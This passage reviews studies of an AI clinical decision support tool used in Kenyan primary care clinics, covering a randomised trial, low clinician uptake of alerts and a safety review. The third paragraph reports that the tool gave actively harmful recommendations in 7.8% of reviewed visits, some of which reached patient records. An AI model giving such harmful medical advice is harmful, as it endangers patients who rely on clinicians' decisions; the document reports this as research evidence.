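The best evidence on patients comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya. Its AI Consult tool reads the electronic record during a visit and warns the clinician about possible errors. An early study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians who used it made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment.

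In a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool. They assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Expert reviewers rated treatment plans as appropriate more often in the group with AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in that group and 2.0% in the other, and the difference was not significant after adjustment for clinic and clinician.

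Clinicians often did not act on the tool's advice. Reviewers judged 91.8% of 1,000 high-severity alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases. Treatment failure was also rare in both groups, which makes an improvement hard to detect. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, detecting a modest benefit in such a setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

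*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), by many of the same researchers, reviewed 1,469 records from an earlier period of use. The tool's management advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of visits, but the reviewers found an actively harmful recommendation in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations reached the final record. Since the advice departed from guidelines in only 14 visits, at least 101 visits had both guideline-consistent advice and a harmful recommendation.

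The Kenyan studies did not compare versions of the tool with and without retrieval, so they cannot show whether retrieved guideline text would have prevented the harmful recommendations. They also don't report errors separately for multi-step questions. No study has yet measured the error rate for such questions in live use or shown that adding retrieval to a model changes what happens to patients.

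The first gap would be easier to close because Feng and colleagues have released their 620 real questions, drawn from a sample in which half the questions included information about a patient. Researchers could give one model the questions that need several steps, with and without the relevant guideline, and have specialists check each step of its answers.
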